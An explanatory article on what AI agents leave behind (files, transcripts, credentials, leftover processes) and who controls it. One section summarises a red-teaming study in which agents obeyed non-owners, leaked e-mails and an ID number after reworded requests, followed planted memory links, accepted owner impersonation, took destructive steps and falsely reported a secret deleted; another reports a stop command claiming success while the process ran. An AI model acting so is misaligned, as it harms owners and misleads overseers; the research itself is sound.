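# Lifecycle and containment of artifacts created by AI agents

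## Agents, artifacts and the stages of an artifact's life

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. People use agents to write software, analyse data and take over office routines. An agent creates artifacts as it works, many of which remain after the task ends: the requested document, but also scripts, logs, notes, copies of data and jobs that run on a timer. Some of these contain confidential information, and some change what the next agent does. People in computing and office administration have long had to decide who may read such artifacts, how long to keep them and who must delete them. These questions arise again with agents because much of what is stored now depends on a model's output, and no longer only on a programmer's decisions.

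### Model, harness and session

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's tools, assembles its prompts and stores its state. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts. One of these is a "state and artifact store" for conversation history, plans, checkpoints, logs, memory records and generated files.

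*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message. That message may be a single line, and Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent wrote or edited on the machine.

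At the time of Bolin's account, Codex resent the whole conversation with every request, so each request was self-contained. The model can use what happened three steps ago only because the harness has included it in the current request. The context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, limits how much the harness can include. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's coding agent, warns that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

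A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the model retains nothing, and only what the agent or the harness has saved remains. For example, *Ark*, a small research agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), keeps the list of its past tool calls only in main memory, so every execution starts with an empty list. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, call this loss between sessions the core challenge of long-running agents, since most complex projects do not fit into one context window. Anything that must survive a session therefore has to be stored outside the model, usually in a file.

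A conversation that seems to continue the next morning depends on a saved file. Claude Code writes each session's messages, tool calls and results to a transcript on disk and, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product, reads that file back when the user resumes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" for the log itself, which the company's hosted service stores separately from the harness so that a new harness can continue the work after a crash. Using "session" only for the run and "transcript" for the log is clearer, because the log remains after the run ends.

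### Deliverables and residue

An artifact is anything an agent or its harness creates that still exists after the task has ended. This definition is deliberately broad and includes even a log file that nobody knew about. Anthropic's glossary uses the word for only one kind of artifact, an interactive web page that Claude Code publishes from a session to a private address.

A deliverable is an artifact the user asked for, and residue is one nobody asked for, such as a log, a checkpoint, a temporary copy or a leftover process. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which measured what agent frameworks leave on disk, defines residue slightly differently. It counts only what the framework stores on its own side and excludes every file the agent produced in its workspace. On a minimal writing task, this residue exceeded the output files by orders of magnitude. That definition suits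 a comparison of frameworks. For questions of responsibility, the user's request is the better test, because people tend to look after what they asked for, while an unrequested helper script can sit in the workspace for years without anyone knowing it is there.

Data that an agent leaves behind can still be useful. SmolAgents, one of the eight frameworks that Yu and colleagues tested, kept nothing and so could not resume an interrupted run. The researchers separate retained data into four groups: the model's own outputs, which generally cannot be regenerated; observations returned by tools, some of which are just as irrecoverable; intermediates such as summaries and snapshots; and duplicates, the only group that is obviously waste.

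Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, argue that keeping only the finished document is often a mistake. In their example, a system writing a policy memo on telehealth first produces evidence digests, a list of criteria and a plan. If a new budget constraint arrives late in the work, someone can revise the saved criteria and rebuild what depends on them, leaving the evidence unchanged. With only the memo, the next author would have to reconstruct the reasoning from its prose. The argument rests on this worked example, not on an experiment. Rosen and Rosen want intermediate work to enter lasting storage through a deliberate step, and they expect that many drafts and working traces will never be stored there.

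### The late-payers report, an invented example

In an invented example, a finance employee asks an agent for a report on customers who pay late. The agent exports 40,000 billing rows from the company's database to a CSV file (a plain-text table) and writes a script that works out how late each customer pays. Along the way, it finds that the real due dates are in a different table from the one it tried first, and it saves a note about the database to memory. It schedules a nightly job to refresh the figures and posts the report to a shared folder. The employee reads the report, finds it useful and closes the window.

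Only the report is a deliverable. The CSV file, the script, the note and the nightly job are residue, although the employee might well have approved the nightly job if asked. No step is malicious, and a human analyst in a hurry might have done the same. But the company now has a second copy of its billing data outside the database, where the database's access rules don't apply, and the person who ordered the work may not know the copy exists.

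### Six kinds of artifact

Files, such as the CSV export, are the simplest kind of artifact. Agents also write many files that they need for an hour or less. Claude Code has a scratchpad folder for these in each session. Anthropic describes the folder as holding intermediate results, helper scripts and drafts that do not belong in the user's project.

The harness produces transcripts and checkpoints. A transcript is the stored record of a session, and a checkpoint is a saved state the run can return to. If the late-payers agent printed some billing rows to check the export, those rows are also in the transcript, because Claude Code and similar harnesses record what passes through a tool. Claude Code stores this record as plain text, including any password that a command prints.

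Memories and instruction files are meant for use in later sessions. A memory is text the agent saves, like the late-payers note about the due dates. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. The late-payers note is sensible to save because it describes how data is laid out. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) lists such descriptions as one of four kinds of knowledge worth carrying over, since they let a model write correct code without reading the raw data again. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains guidance that the harness loads into the prompt.

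A cache is a copy that software keeps to avoid repeating work. If the agent's script needed a charting library, the package manager that downloaded it probably kept a copy for next time. Caches are easy to overlook because people never need to open them in ordinary use.

A derived dataset is computed from other data. One example is a table of average payment delay per customer, made from the 40,000-row export. The table is far smaller than the export but may be more sensitive, and it remains after the export is gone.

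The last kind is effects elsewhere: scheduled jobs, accounts, posts and published packages, which are on systems outside the agent's own workspace or keep acting after the session. The nightly refresh job belongs here. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state in agents, groups messages, payments and records in outside systems as external commitments, which the agent no longer fully owns once it has made them. This makes them harder to undo. Claude Code can rewind its own file edits from snapshots, but according to Anthropic's guide, it can't rewind actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. A scheduled job will also run even if the action someone authorised last week is no longer permitted today. Ding and colleagues note that permission can lapse in this way for stored triggers in general.

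An artifact can be of more than one kind. The late-payers report is a file, and in the shared folder it is also a post. In practice, it is important to consider each role separately, because deleting a local file doesn't delete the copy that colleagues can open.

### From creation to deletion

An artifact's life has six stages: creation, storage, re-use, spread, retention and deletion. For the CSV file, creation is the query that writes the 40,000 rows, and it determines how much data the file holds. Storage is where the file is saved, which determines who can open it and whether a backup program copies it. Re-use begins when a later session finds the file and works from it, though its figures may be a month old by then. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Memorix* that later sessions frequently re-read the snapshots, intermediate results and tool outputs that agents leave behind.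 Spread is the movement of the file or its contents to other people and systems, by e-mail for example. Retention is how long the file stays, either because somebody decided to keep it or because nobody made a decision. Deletion removes the file and ideally also deals with its copies and any artifacts derived from it.

The stages do not always follow in this order. Re-use and spread create new artifacts, each with its own lifecycle, so the table of average delays may be at the creation stage when the export it was made from is already due for deletion.

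Ding and colleagues use a finer sequence of ten operations, from observing and writing to forgetting, auditing and rollback (undoing the consequences of a bad record). They coded 435 works by which of these operations each one addresses. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting appears in only 66 and rollback in 27. They describe their corpus as a scoped map and not a census, and the counts reflect what researchers study, which is not quite the same as what products do.

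In their survey, Ding and colleagues consider whether controls are missing because most agent state is disposable. If so, overwriting a wrong preference is good enough and elaborate deletion would be wasted effort. They accept this for short-lived state, but where state is both retained and consequential, they regard missing controls as a design choice that nobody has defended. In the late-payers case, it hardly matters whether the script is kept or lost, but someone needs to decide what to do with the billing export and the nightly job.

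### What sets agent output apart

Ordinary programs also leave logs, temporary files and caches, but the programmer has fixed in advance what they write and where, and an administrator can learn this from the documentation or the source code. A harness is an ordinary program in this way, so its transcripts and snapshots are predictable. The model, however, decides during the run whether the late-payers agent exports 40,000 rows or only the 900 that matter, and whether it saves a note at all. A second run of the same request could therefore leave different artifacts.

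The other difference is how a later reader treats the text. A log line from an ordinary program is read by a person, or by another program that expects a fixed format. Text that an agent leaves may go into the prompt of a later model, where it can work as an instruction. Some products do this by design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that in Cline and Gemini CLI the model writes its own persistent instructions, which the harness loads into the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) of future sessions. Codex CLI does something similar with a background process that extracts memories without the model explicitly deciding what to remember. Five other agents in the study carry nothing over from one task to the next, so this is a design choice.

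Conventional software also writes things that other software obeys, such as configuration files and scripts, so the contrast is partly one of degree. But in conventional software, a file's format and location usually determine whether anything will execute it. A model reads a warning, a fact and an order as the same sort of text, and Ding and colleagues observe that in many agents' stores only a tag distinguishes a remembered fact from a procedure to follow. If the late-payers note had ended with the remark that the due dates are reliable and need no checking, the next session would receive that remark as guidance, even after the finance department had changed the table.

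### Records management and least privilege

Two established practices, both older than language models, are relevant to artifacts like these. One is records management, the discipline of deciding which documents an organisation keeps as evidence of its activities, who looks after them and when to destroy them. Its central tool is the retention schedule, which sets how long each class of record is kept and what happens to it afterwards.

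Least privilege is the principle that a program or user gets only the access the job needs. The late-payers agent would get permission to read the billing columns the report uses, for as long as the work takes, and no standing permission to schedule jobs.

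## What an agent run leaves on disk

A retention schedule starts from an inventory of what exists, and little had been inventoried for agents before July 2026. The usual benchmarks report whether an agent completed its task and what the model calls cost, but not what remained afterwards. Yu and colleagues built AgentFootprint to measure this for eight agent frameworks, which are software libraries that developers use to build harnesses. The amount left on disk varies widely between frameworks, and much of the variation comes from how each framework saves its state rather than how well the agent does the task.

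### How AgentFootprint counts

An agent run scatters files across the project folder, session databases and hidden folders in the user's home directory, so the size of any one folder is a poor measure of what the run leaves behind. Yu and colleagues gave every run a fresh sandbox with its own isolated workspace and home directory. They listed all files before and after the run and counted whatever was new or had grown. In the main comparison, every framework had the same model, tools and task text, and saved its state as its documentation describes for sessions that must survive a restart. The study included 1,061 runs, some of them repeats with other models or altered settings. The measurements exclude package caches shared between tasks, the system's temporary folders and anything on remote services, so they probably understate what a run leaves on a real machine.

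Besides retained bytes, the benchmark reports a duplication factor and a growth exponent. The duplication factor is the total size of the stored content divided by its size with duplicates removed. The growth exponent describes how retained bytes increase as the agent works for more rounds.

Each framework also gets a score from 0 to 3 for whether someone could rebuild the conversation history from its files. A framework scores 0 if it keeps nothing, 1 if it keeps data without separating the individual model calls, and 2 if it separates the calls but the tool outputs are incomplete. It scores 3 if the files hold a complete and exact record of the conversation the model received at each step.

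### A 15.7-fold spread

In the main test, the agent had ten documents of about 60 KB each and answered five questions about codes hidden in the text. The researchers instructed it to reread files it had already opened. Each framework ran ten such tasks three times. The table gives the averages, except for the growth exponents, which come from a separate test. The last column gives the size after the researchers removed duplicate content from a subset of the runs.

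| Framework | Kept per task | Duplication factor | Growth exponent | History score | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | 1.74 | 3 | 0.50 MB |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 8.4 | 1.95 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 MB | 1.8 | 1.15 | 3 | 0.36 MB |
| Agno | 1.15 MB | 2.5 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.06 MB |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 MB | 4.2 | 1.88 | 3 | 0.09 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
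| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |

LangGraph kept 15.7 times as many bytes as CrewAI, although both answered every question correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to LangGraph, because the conversation can't be rebuilt from CrewAI's files. But the gap is about as wide between LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which preserve the same history. The SDK kept only 0.33 MB, has the top history score and also answered every question correctly. Only AutoGen, at 86% correct, and Agno, at 99.3%, missed any answers.

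Some of the spread could come from the agents' behaviour, since one agent may read more files than another. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues replayed one scripted run, with three file reads totalling 183 KB and one answer, through the seven frameworks that save anything. The retained data still ranged from 188 KB for LlamaIndex to 1,254 KB for InfiAgent, a 6.7-fold difference that comes entirely from how the frameworks store data.

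Published run records vary even more in size. Yu and colleagues collected 108 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on real software issues, and found that the submissions' average record size ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per problem. They found no detectable correlation between record size and the share of problems solved. Teams chose which files to export, so these records are weaker evidence of what was on their disks.

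### Why the volume can grow faster than the work

In the growth test, the agent repeatedly read the same 2 KB status file for 25, 50, 100 or 200 rounds. After 200 rounds, LangGraph had left 323 MB on disk, roughly 800 times the total text returned by the file reads (about 400 KB).

LangGraph, AutoGen and LlamaIndex save the full message history at every step. If each round adds one unit of text, the saves from T rounds contain 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 units in total, which grows roughly with the square of T. For example, a 200-round conversation is 200 units long, but its saves contain 20,100 units.

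Yu and colleagues fitted the measurements to S = cT^α, where S is the retained bytes, T is the number of rounds, c is a constant for each framework and α is the growth exponent. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the bytes by 2^α, which is 2 when α is 1 and about 3.9 at AutoGen's 1.95. The formula gives a factor of about 58 for the three doublings from 25 to 200 rounds. AutoGen's actual total rose by a factor of about 60, from 1.7 MB to 102 MB. LangGraph has a lower exponent than AutoGen but left more data, because it had already saved 10 MB after 25 rounds.

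The exponent summarises the measured range and is no basis for predicting the total at 10,000 rounds. Between 100 and 200 rounds, LangGraph's total only about doubled, from 153 MB to 323 MB. Yu and colleagues suspect that the checkpoint store consolidates its data in that range, but did not confirm this.

Resuming a session doesn't require such growth. LlamaIndex left 56 MB after 200 rounds because the test setup kept every snapshot, as the documented recipe does. The newest snapshot was only 645 KB. The OpenAI Agents SDK appends each message to its log only once, so its total stayed small.

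Long-lived conversations can leave more data on disk than the main test suggests. Ten identical tasks left 95.2 MB in one continuing LangGraph thread, compared with 5.8 MB in ten fresh sandboxes, because each new task in the thread saved the history of the earlier tasks again. If the late-payers agent ran on such a framework and printed billing rows early in a long conversation, the framework would store those customers' details again at every later step.

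### Why the duplicates were hard to see

A compression program shrank LangGraph's checkpoint database 142-fold, which is hard to explain unless the database contains a great deal of repetition. Yu and colleagues detected almost none of it when they cut the database into chunks and looked for identical ones, a common way to find duplicate data. They got a duplication factor of 1.01.

The copies were there, but their raw bytes differed. LangGraph saves its state in SQLite, a database format that splits long values across 4 KB pages, with headers and pointers in between. Two copies of the same document therefore break at different places, and their chunks don't match. JSON, a text format for structured data, rewrites certain characters. A line break, for example, becomes a backslash followed by the letter n, so a document inside a JSON record no longer matches the original file byte for byte.

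Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of page breaks by extracting each database cell and log line before comparing them. This raised the measured duplication factor for the same database from 1.01 to 12.1. To find copies that JSON had altered, they searched for sample passages in both original and altered form. Anyone searching a disk for copies of a confidential document faces the same difficulty, and those copies can remain after the original is deleted.

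### What the extra bytes buy

Retained data is useful when something goes wrong. Yu and colleagues gave an agent a code, ended the process, started a new one and asked for the code. All six frameworks with a history score of 3 could supply it. CrewAI could not, and SmolAgents had kept nothing to resume from. The researchers also recorded 194 model calls from the six frameworks as they happened and rebuilt the conversation behind each one from the saved files.

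A short task that runs to the end doesn't need any of these saved files. With saving switched off, five of the frameworks produced answers about as good as before and left nothing on disk, but nobody could have resumed or checked those runs.

Some of the data above the minimum serves functions that the history score doesn't cover. LangGraph can also restore an agent's position in a larger workflow, according to its documentation, and AutoGen keeps an event log for debugging. When Yu and colleagues cut LangGraph and LlamaIndex down to the conversation history, each stored about 0.31 MB per task, with the same accuracy and history score. That was enough for a complete history in this test, so the rest of LangGraph's 5.10 MB is duplication or serves some other purpose.

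Much of the duplication can also be avoided without losing data. Yu and colleagues wrote a content-addressed store, which identifies each long piece of text by a fingerprint computed from its content. It keeps one copy and replaces the others with references. This cut retention by a factor of 4.8 (OpenAI Agents SDK) to 32.7 (AutoGen). All 310 files passed the checks after restoration, and every framework kept its history score. The program is a demonstration of about 300 lines that processes the files after a run, and the frameworks cannot read its compact form directly. Sharing text between records also complicates deletion, since several records may depend on the same piece.

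The largest single figure from ordinary business use comes from a system that prepares supply-chain quotes and runs on InfiAgent, a framework that Yu helped to develop. One task left 131 MB, of which 2.6 MB were deliverables and 49 MB were copies of the input workbook and reference material. Another 79 MB, about 30 times the size of the deliverables, were residue, mostly raw traces and runtime logs. This task was unusually heavy; the median in the audited part of the system was 715 KB. The operator puts the total at about 56 GB after roughly 1,000 rounds of work.

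A company can easily afford 56 GB of disk space. Yu and colleagues worry more about the obligations to protect the retained data, search it when a court or customer asks, and eventually delete it. How demanding these obligations are depends on what the files contain.

### Credentials, transcripts, permissions and project maps

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues what four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI) store in a user's home directory. Kramer compiled the catalogue for SpecterOps, a security company, as part of a toolkit for authorised security testers and defenders.

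The most sensitive files contain credentials. The login files of Codex and Claude Code may hold access tokens, which let software act as the user without asking for a password, and refresh tokens, which can renew access after an access token expires. Claude Code's settings can include keys for cloud services and for other companies' models. Someone who obtains a valid token may be able to use the agent's account as its owner.

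Transcripts often contain internal addresses and file paths, and sometimes a password that somebody typed into a prompt. They also keep content the agent fetched from outside. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in isolated containers and found that the fetched content was still in the transcript after the task ended in all 15 runs.

Other files record which commands the agent may run without asking, which folders it trusts and whether a sandbox restricts it. Some also contain details of the user's work, such as the locations of code repositories, recently opened files, development plans and the outside services the agent is connected to, such as databases and ticketing systems.

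These four products are not unusual. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through messaging apps, and found credentials for Telegram and WhatsApp, keys for model providers, and images and voice notes that users had uploaded. It considers session transcripts the richest source for an investigator because they record the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as the conversation.

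A transcript is the best source for an intruder as well as for an investigator. File permissions may keep out other users of the computer, but a program running under the owner's account can often read everything the owner can. Much of what a transcript contains was on developers' machines before agents arrived, but it was spread over browsers, command histories and editors. A transcript puts it in one place and in order, with an explanation of what the user was trying to achieve. From the late-payers transcript, an intruder could learn where the billing database is, which table has the real due dates and where the finance department shares its reports, even if the file contained no password.

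Kramer shows where such data can be, using examples from his own computers. He did not survey how many company machines hold working credentials or confidential transcripts. File names and formats also change with new versions, so a list made in summer 2026 needs regular updates.

He recommends that defenders start with an inventory. An administrator can list the known agent folders on each machine and record their owners, read permissions, sizes and last-modified dates without opening any file. This is often enough to notice a login file with loose permissions or a large store of old transcripts. How long those transcripts stay depends on each product's retention settings.

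Monitoring is harder because an intruder only has to read a file, and many monitoring tools record only changes. The standard file events on macOS do not confirm that anyone read a file. Windows can log reads, but only after an administrator turns on auditing for those files. Linux tools can also record file access, but they produce a great many log entries. Kramer also points to the account activity logs that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to business customers, which show use of an account from outside the machine.

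### Sandboxes that nobody removes

Many agents work in a container, a sandbox with its own system files and installed packages, which can take up far more space than the logs. *ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 GB per sandbox for a lightweight coding agent and more than 10 GB for OpenHands, a larger one. When OpenHands ran on a common setup, with vLLM serving the model and Kubernetes managing the containers, disk use grew linearly with the number of tasks processed until it exceeded the system's capacity, because nothing removed the containers' files when a task ended.

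The cause is a lack of coordination. The model server treats each model call as a separate request, so it can't distinguish an agent that is waiting for a tool from one that has finished. The container manager also gets no signal when an agent finishes. ThunderAgent tracks each task as a whole and tears down its sandbox, network ports and other resources when the task ends. With ThunderAgent, disk use stayed nearly constant, and Kang and colleagues report up to a 4.2-fold saving in disk space.

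Leaving a sandbox in place while the agent is still working can cost less than repeatedly tearing it down. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compared the two using the prices of an Amazon cloud service. Tearing down the sandbox after each tool call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but repeatedly saving and restoring its state raised the total bill to 4.9 times that of a permanent sandbox. After the task ends, this reason for keeping the sandbox applies only if somebody intends to resume the work, since otherwise there is no later restore to pay for.

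Finished agents can also block capacity without using any disk space. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) cites a bug report about OpenClaw in which subagents, helpers started by another agent, held their execution slots for more than 11 minutes after finishing. New requests had to wait until a person intervened. The paper then simulates a scheduler that checks every five seconds for model turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds. Under high load, the scheduler reduced the number of such turns from 29 to 7, although the abstract gives this last figure as zero. The simulation assumes that half of the stuck turns succeed on a second attempt, so the benefit in a real system could be quite different.

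### Processes that keep running

A coding agent usually runs as a group of processes, such as the main program, a shell and perhaps a test runner or a browser. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) forcibly stopped three Claude Code agents mid-task. When he ended only each agent's main process, three other processes kept running and occupied 525 MiB of main memory. No processes remained when he had launched the agents through tmux, a common terminal session manager, or through his own tool, MemMux. In another experiment, where all sessions finished normally, every launcher cleaned up completely, so what remains can depend on both how an agent is started and how it stops.

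These leftovers are hard to trace because a process is linked to its agent through its parent process, and that link is lost if the parent exits first. The operating system then assigns the child to a general-purpose process called init. MemMux therefore signals the whole process group while the main process is still alive. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that registers every background command under an ID and also ends the entire process group, so that stopping a development server stops the file watchers it started.

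Cleaning up too eagerly can lose an agent's unsaved work. MemMux records the state of any uncommitted code before it terminates an agent to free memory. In Muku's single trial of this feature, the changed files survived, but a person would still have had to resume the work by hand.

A stop command may report success while the process keeps running. Li and colleagues tested this five times with each of their three coding agents. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Claude Code reported that the task had stopped and removed it from its task list, but the process kept running, so a user who relied on the list would not know about it. These results apply to the versions tested, and the researchers have notified the vendors.

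## Who controls what an agent has made

Somebody has to be able to stop a leftover process or delete an old billing export, and it isn't always the person who ordered the work. Control over an artifact consists of the powers to read it, change it, delete it and answer for it. Whoever answers for an artifact has to explain why it exists and put things right if it causes harm. For an agent's artifacts, these powers are often split among the user, the user's employer, the operator who runs the agent, the provider of the model, and the host of any site the agent writes to.

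### How control depends on where the artifact is

An operating system records an owner for each file, normally the account running the program that created it. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under the user's own account, so its files carry the user's name and permissions, and nothing marks them as the agent's. An administrator who finds the late-payers export six months later will see 40,000 billing rows that the finance employee seems to have saved. Only the transcript, if it still exists, could show that the agent created the file.

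A hosted agent runs on its provider's computers and writes to storage there. The provider is therefore the custodian, the party that holds an artifact and can in practice keep, disclose or delete it. The user can do whatever the product allows, such as download a file or press a delete button, but the provider controls what happens to the stored copy. The provider sets its own retention periods, and a court can order it to preserve material that users have deleted.

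Even a local agent can leave data with a second custodian. If its model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the conversation there with each request, including any billing rows the agent has printed. Deleting the transcript on the laptop does not delete any copy the provider has kept.

When an agent posts something on another site, the user may be able to edit or remove the visible version, but the site's operator controls the stored data, earlier versions and backups.

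The table applies this to the late-payers example. It assumes that the agent ran on the employee's work laptop under the employee's account, that the nightly job runs on a company server, and that an outside company hosts the shared folder and the model.

| Artifact | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can delete it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV export | Employee, IT staff, programs under the employee's account | The same | The same, but only IT staff can remove backups | The employer, towards its customers |
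| Script | As for the export | As for the export | As for the export | The employee, who may not know it exists |
| Memory note | Employee, IT staff, later sessions of the agent | The same | The same | Nobody in particular |
| Nightly job | Employee, server administrators | The same | The same | The employee, whose account it uses |
| Report in the shared folder | Everyone with access to the folder | Everyone with editing rights | The folder's owner and the host | The employee, as its apparent author |
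| Transcript | Employee and IT staff; the provider for what it received | Each party for its own copy | Each party for its own copy | Employer and provider, each for its own copy |

The last column is the least certain. The employee never asked for the export and the company never approved it, but customers whose details leak from it will complain to the company. Inside the company, the file's owner field lists the employee, which is a weak basis for deciding who was at fault. The memory note is a harder case, because it could put wrong information into another person's session next year and no one is responsible for checking it.

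### The confused deputy

Permissions alone do not determine who can use an agent's access, because an agent can act for someone who has no permission. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer with many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose the file for its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

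The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler the permission together with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the user was allowed to.

An agent can get into the same position. Suppose the late-payers agent also reads comments on the shared report. A salesperson with no access to the billing database asks in a comment for three customers' payment histories. The agent queries the database with the finance employee's permissions and adds the answer to the report. The database has applied its access rules correctly, but the salesperson now has the data. The database log shows an ordinary query by someone in finance.

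Microsoft distinguishes three ways for an agent to get access in its office software. An agent can act on behalf of a user at the time of a request, act as an application with its own permissions, or have its own user identity. An agent with its own user identity has persistent access that accumulates as people share content with it. The documentation, written for a preview in May 2026, warns that anyone who can interact with such an agent may receive answers that draw on its full access unless guardrails are in place. A file that one employee forwards to the agent can later appear in an answer to another employee.

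Microsoft filters what some of its own agents can use in a reply. For example, its sales agent should not see unrelated deals when it writes to a customer. For agents from other companies, Microsoft supplies sensitivity labels and other signals but does not control how they behave while running. An administrator can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls.

### Agents that took orders from strangers

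Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents treat requests from people who are not their owners. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents running on OpenClaw and tried to make them fail. Each agent ran around the clock on a hosted virtual machine with 20 GB of persistent storage, and could use e-mail and the chat service Discord, run any shell command and edit its own instruction files. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its configuration, and most of the researchers were non-owners with no authority over it.

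The agents complied with most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, even when a request made little sense and did not benefit the owner. They listed folders, created files and transferred data. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent e-mails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated messages.

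Refusals depended heavily on wording. The agent Jarvis would not give out a social security number from an e-mail, but disclosed it when a non-owner asked for the whole message. Refusals also varied between agents. Doug refused a request to move a file, while Mira, which had the same owner and model, complied.

Non-owners could also change what an agent relied on. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server and save a link to them in its memory file. Although the owner controlled the memory file, the rules were on a GitHub page that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a list of supposedly banned members to the page and asked Ash to enforce the bans, and Ash removed people from the server.

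A non-owner got Ash to disable the owner's mail set-up, but not to delete a message stored by the e-mail provider, Proton. The non-owner had asked Ash to delete an e-mail containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting e-mails. After the non-owner approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its local mail software and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox on Proton's website, because the reset had not affected Proton's storage.

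In another test, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to the owner's. Ash noticed the deception in the existing channel because the user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

### Short requests that left endless processes

Shapira and colleagues also tried to draw agents into endless loops. In the first attempt, a non-owner asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped, which was sensible.

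The second request was to write the time of each check into a file and monitor whether the file went stale. Ash started two background shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the set-up was complete. Both scripts were loops with no stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the likely problems, including that the processes would be hard to stop later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

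In a later attempt, a non-owner told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text providers use to measure model use. Flux also created a cron job, a task that runs on a timer, to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Little computing was wasted, since one long coding session can use far more tokens than that. The scripts and the cron job are more worrying because they changed the owner's server in response to a stranger's passing request. The whole burden fell on the owner, who hadn't asked for any of it. In a related test, a non-owner asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations, and both kept a file that grew with each exchange. The same person then disabled the mail server by sending ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The agents did not tell the owner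 that their storage use was growing.

These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They gave the agents unusually broad access, and OpenClaw's scheduler was so unreliable at the time that many timed tasks never ran. Agents also resisted some attacks. Jarvis, for instance, refused to alter stored e-mails directly, although it technically could have done so. Better software could fix some of the problems, such as the missing tool for deleting e-mail. Shapira and colleagues consider the confusion over authority harder to fix, because a model reads instructions and data in the same way and cannot reliably verify who wrote them.

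Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the damage. For the mail reset, their candidates include the non-owner who asked for it, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework and the provider of the model. They also list the agent, but it can't pay for repairs, and they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

### Separate identities and human sponsors

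An organisation can make an agent's actions easier to trace by giving the agent its own account. Microsoft offers this in Entra Agent ID, an extension of the directory where its business customers manage their accounts. Administrators or developers define a blueprint, a template for a type of agent, and then create agent identities from it. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with its Copilot Studio to these identities, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to the company's documentation.

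Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor at creation. The sponsor is a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Owners, who are optional, handle technical matters such as settings and credentials. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the user becomes the sponsor by default. A group can also be a sponsor, which provides cover when someone is away but may leave no single person who feels responsible.

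According to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), the sponsor record should quickly show who is responsible for a given agent and which agents a given person is responsible for. A sponsor can disable an agent, or delete it in a way that an administrator can reverse. A sponsor can't switch the agent back on, according to a September correction to the documentation recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This division is sensible because a worried team leader can stop an agent at once, but only someone with technical responsibility can restart it.

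All these powers apply to the agent's identity. If a sponsor disables the late-payers agent, the agent can no longer sign in, but the CSV file stays on the laptop and colleagues can still open the report. The sponsor is responsible for the agent but may not know what it has created.

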